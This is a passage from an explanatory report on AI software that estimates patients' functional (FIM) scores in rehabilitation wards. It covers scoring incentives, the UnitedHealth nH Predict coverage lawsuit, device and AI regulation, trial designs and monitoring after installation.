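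*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that clinicians make their own assessment before they see the software's. It also suggests including deliberately wrong recommendations in their training. Scoring patients before seeing the estimate would protect a therapist's judgement, but it would lose most of the time the software saves. A ward could require this only for items where an error can cause a fall, such as transfers, toileting and walking, and for a random sample of the rest.

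### When scores affect a hospital's income

Japan's convalescent wards have a financial reason to record low scores at admission. Their performance index is patients' total gain on the motor items divided by their length of stay, which is measured as a fraction of the maximum allowed for their condition. If the average gain is 20 points and the average stay is half the maximum, the index is 20 / 0.5, or 40. If staff score each new patient two points lower, the index rises to 22 / 0.5, or 44, even though patients' recovery is unchanged. Lower admission scores can also help a ward meet its quota of severe cases, because a patient given a total score of 55 instead of 57 counts as severe.

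Scores can drift without anyone falsifying them. A rater who hesitates between 4 and 5 may choose 4 at admission and 5 at discharge, and can honestly justify the 4 by citing the manual's rule to record the lowest level.

An incentive to change ratings does not prove that wards have changed them. Falling admission scores would be ambiguous evidence, because the quota also rewards wards for admitting more dependent patients. A better test would compare a patient's discharge score at one hospital with the admission score at the next, because the first hospital has an incentive to rate high and the second to rate low. Such gaps can have other causes. In 1993, long before Medicare tied payment to FIM ratings, Segal found higher self-care scores at the centre patients were leaving than at the one they entered.

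An even better test would be to film the same patients at admission and discharge, then have trained raters from elsewhere score the films in random order without knowing which came first. If the outside raters' scores showed an average gain of 16 points on the filmed items and the ward's scores showed 20, a likely explanation would be that ward staff rated strictly at admission and generously at discharge.

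Software could expose drift in staff scores or make it worse, depending on its training. Suppose a patient's true total is 60 throughout the stay, but staff habitually record 58 at admission and 62 at discharge. Software that learns from these scores and can identify the stage of the stay, for instance from the date or the words "first session", will learn to report a four-point gain that did not occur, and it will agree very closely with the staff. If it cannot identify the stage, it will average the two habits and return about 60 both times, which would expose the drift.

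A model that was not trained on the hospital's scores, like the one in Moriyama, cannot learn the drift from them. It can still learn the drift from the notes if therapists describe difficulties more fully for new patients than for patients about to leave.

Automation also creates a new way to inflate gains. If estimates from repeated recordings of an unchanged patient have a standard deviation of 4 points, the lowest of three will be about 3.4 points too low on average, and the highest about 3.4 too high. A ward that submitted the lowest-scoring of three recordings at admission and the highest-scoring of three at discharge would report an average gain of nearly 7 points for patients who had not changed. Payment rules could prevent this by requiring hospitals to keep every recording and to designate the one that counts before the software scores it.

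Medicare dropped the FIM to cut duplicated paperwork, so its decision is not evidence of such drift. Rehabilitation hospitals had been recording patients' function twice, once with the FIM and once with Section GG, the set of items that CMS was introducing across different kinds of post-hospital care. In its payment rule for the 2019 fiscal year, CMS explained that it was removing the FIM because Section GG could support payment by itself.

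### The dispute over nH Predict

An American lawsuit concerns an insurer's use of nH Predict, a related prediction tool. The tool does not estimate a patient's current FIM score, so evidence about its accuracy would not apply to software that does.

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says the tool uses the experience of similar patients to make predictions about people in skilled nursing facilities, which provide daily nursing or therapy after a hospital stay. The predictions include how much function a patient will gain, how long the stay will last, how intensive therapy will be and how much help the patient will need after leaving. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, uses the tool when it manages care for members of private Medicare plans.

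The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients and families joined the case later. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage, contrary to its own insurance documents.

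UnitedHealth denies this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed staff, can approve care but cannot refuse it. It says only doctors can refuse care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. The company acknowledges that coordinators use the predictions to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. Even if this account is accurate, a prediction could affect care. If the tool predicts 14 days for a woman who needs 25, her first review may come early, and a doctor could end her coverage at any review.

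Critics often cite a 90% error rate for nH Predict, which Potter, himself a critic of the insurance industry, traces to the plaintiffs' claim that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nothing would be known about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true share of wrong denials may be far below 90%. A reversal also concerns a coverage decision, so it does not measure how far a predicted length of stay was from the number of days the patient needed.

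The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. NaviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone.

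Potter also reports, citing the news outlet STAT, that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a prediction of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If staff met such a target, the tool would look almost perfectly accurate in later data, because the prediction would have determined the length of the stay. Those data would be a poor basis for testing or retraining the tool, since they would reflect how closely staff followed its predictions.

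The case may never establish how accurate nH Predict is. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern whether the company kept its contractual promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The order of 9 March 2026 requires UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how the tool works, its intended benefits and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that the plaintiffs won at least part of what they wanted in six of seven categories. But the company can withhold the data, rules and source code, which outsiders would need to test the predictions.

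No court had ruled on the central allegation by early September 2026. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. These dates may have moved, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September postponed one deadline and told both sides to propose changes to others. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) of 4 September, UnitedHealth again denied liability and argued that a class action would be inappropriate.

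### Medical-device and AI rules

Whether a FIM estimator counts as a medical device depends mainly on its stated purpose and its input. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians, only if clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals. An estimator that uses video or motion sensors would probably be a device, while one that uses notes and displays the relevant passages might not be.

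Different rules apply to software that insurers use to manage coverage. In February 2024, CMS told private Medicare plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must consider the patient's own condition.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. An independent body must assess such software before it is sold. The EU's AI Act treats AI in these devices as high-risk and adds requirements for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. It also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias.

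Those duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation still applies in the meantime to hospital software that counts as a medical device.

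Japan regulates software as a medical device under its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, but exempts programs whose failure would pose almost no risk to health. A program that only records scores might be exempt, while one that recommends when a patient can walk alone probably would not. Japan's AI law of 2025 sets out principles and government responsibilities but no penalties for developers. A ward that wanted to claim payment based on software scores would also have to confirm that the fee rules accept them in place of staff ratings.

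Few rehabilitation products have reached this stage. Song and colleagues found that regulators' authorisations for AI in stroke care mainly cover certain uses of brain imaging soon after the stroke. Authorisation would not prove that patients benefit, because a regulator can accept a score as accurate enough for its stated purpose without evidence that wards using it have fewer falls.

### Silent trials

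In a silent trial, the software runs on a ward's current patients, but staff do not see its estimates. Researchers compare the estimates with ratings that staff make in the usual way. Because staff don't see the estimates, errors can't harm patients and the estimates can't influence the ratings.

Such a trial can reveal problems that do not appear in stored data. Notes may arrive hours late, a cleaner may move the camera, and patients may refuse to be filmed. Researchers should count every patient from admission, including those the software did not score.

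A silent trial cannot show whether staff would use the estimates well. Staff might ignore the estimates, trust them too much, or stop making the careful observations that the notes and the software depend on.

### Trials of the effect on patients

An impact trial gives the estimates to some staff but not others and compares their patients' outcomes. Randomising whole wards is usually better than randomising individual patients, because a therapist who sees estimates for half of her patients may start to judge the other half differently. The outcomes should include falls, length of stay, hours of therapy and independence at discharge. Raters who do not know which wards had the software should measure independence, because errors in the software's own scores could bias the result.

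Trials like this need to be large. Suppose 10% of patients fall during their stay and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 7%. With individual randomisation, the number of patients in each group would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² = 1,351

Patients on the same ward share nurses and floors, so their risks are similar. If each ward contributes 50 patients and the correlation between patients on the same ward is 0.02, the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Each group needs about 2,700 patients on 54 wards. Detecting a change in length of stay might require fewer patients, but a trial that measured only length of stay could miss an increase in falls among patients sent home too early.

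Wards with software could do better than wards without it because staff pay more attention to function, whatever the quality of the estimates. Nishiyama and colleagues mention a Japanese study that treated the introduction of routine FIM scoring as an intervention in itself. A third group of wards, where staff rate patients more often without software, would separate this effect from that of the estimates.

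No published trial appears to have shown that automated functional scoring changed outcomes for patients. Song and colleagues reviewed 108 publications from 2010 to March 2025 on AI in stroke rehabilitation and found little evidence on outcomes that matter to patients. The later FIM studies from Hiroshima and Moriyama compared estimated scores with existing ratings and did not use the estimates to change patients' care.

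### Monitoring after installation

Accuracy is harder to check once staff can see the estimates, because they may copy them. In Moriyama, 46% of the model's estimates were exactly right. If therapists on another ward copied 60% of such estimates and scored the rest independently, the software would appear to be exactly right on 78% of the items (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.46). A new version trained on those scores would reproduce the earlier version's mistakes.

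Hospitals can avoid this by having trained raters score a random sample of patients each month without seeing the estimates. With 50 patients and errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point on an item, a hospital could measure the average error to within about 0.3 points. That is enough to detect an update that overrates everyone by half a point, but checking each level or diagnosis separately would require combining several months of scores.

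The average error can also change when the mix of patients changes, even if the model, note-taking and staff stay the same. Nishiyama and colleagues found that errors tended to grow with age among patients with strokes and hip fractures, so the average error could rise on a ward that began to admit older patients. Monthly checks should therefore record patients' characteristics, such as age, as well as the size of the errors.

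Comparing therapists' corrections with blinded ratings also helps show how many of the software's errors go uncorrected. If blinded ratings indicate that 25 of every 100 classifications are wrong, but therapists change only five, at least 20 errors remain. A fall in corrections is a sign of improvement only if the blinded ratings also show fewer errors.

After comparing an update with the old version on stored cases, developers should run it for a few weeks before showing staff its scores. In the United States and Japan, a manufacturer can ask the regulator to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that updates within agreed limits don't each need a full new application. The hospital should still set its own limits before installation. It should decide how often the software may classify patients who need a helper as independent, who may switch it off, and how staff will rate patients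 the next morning if that happens.
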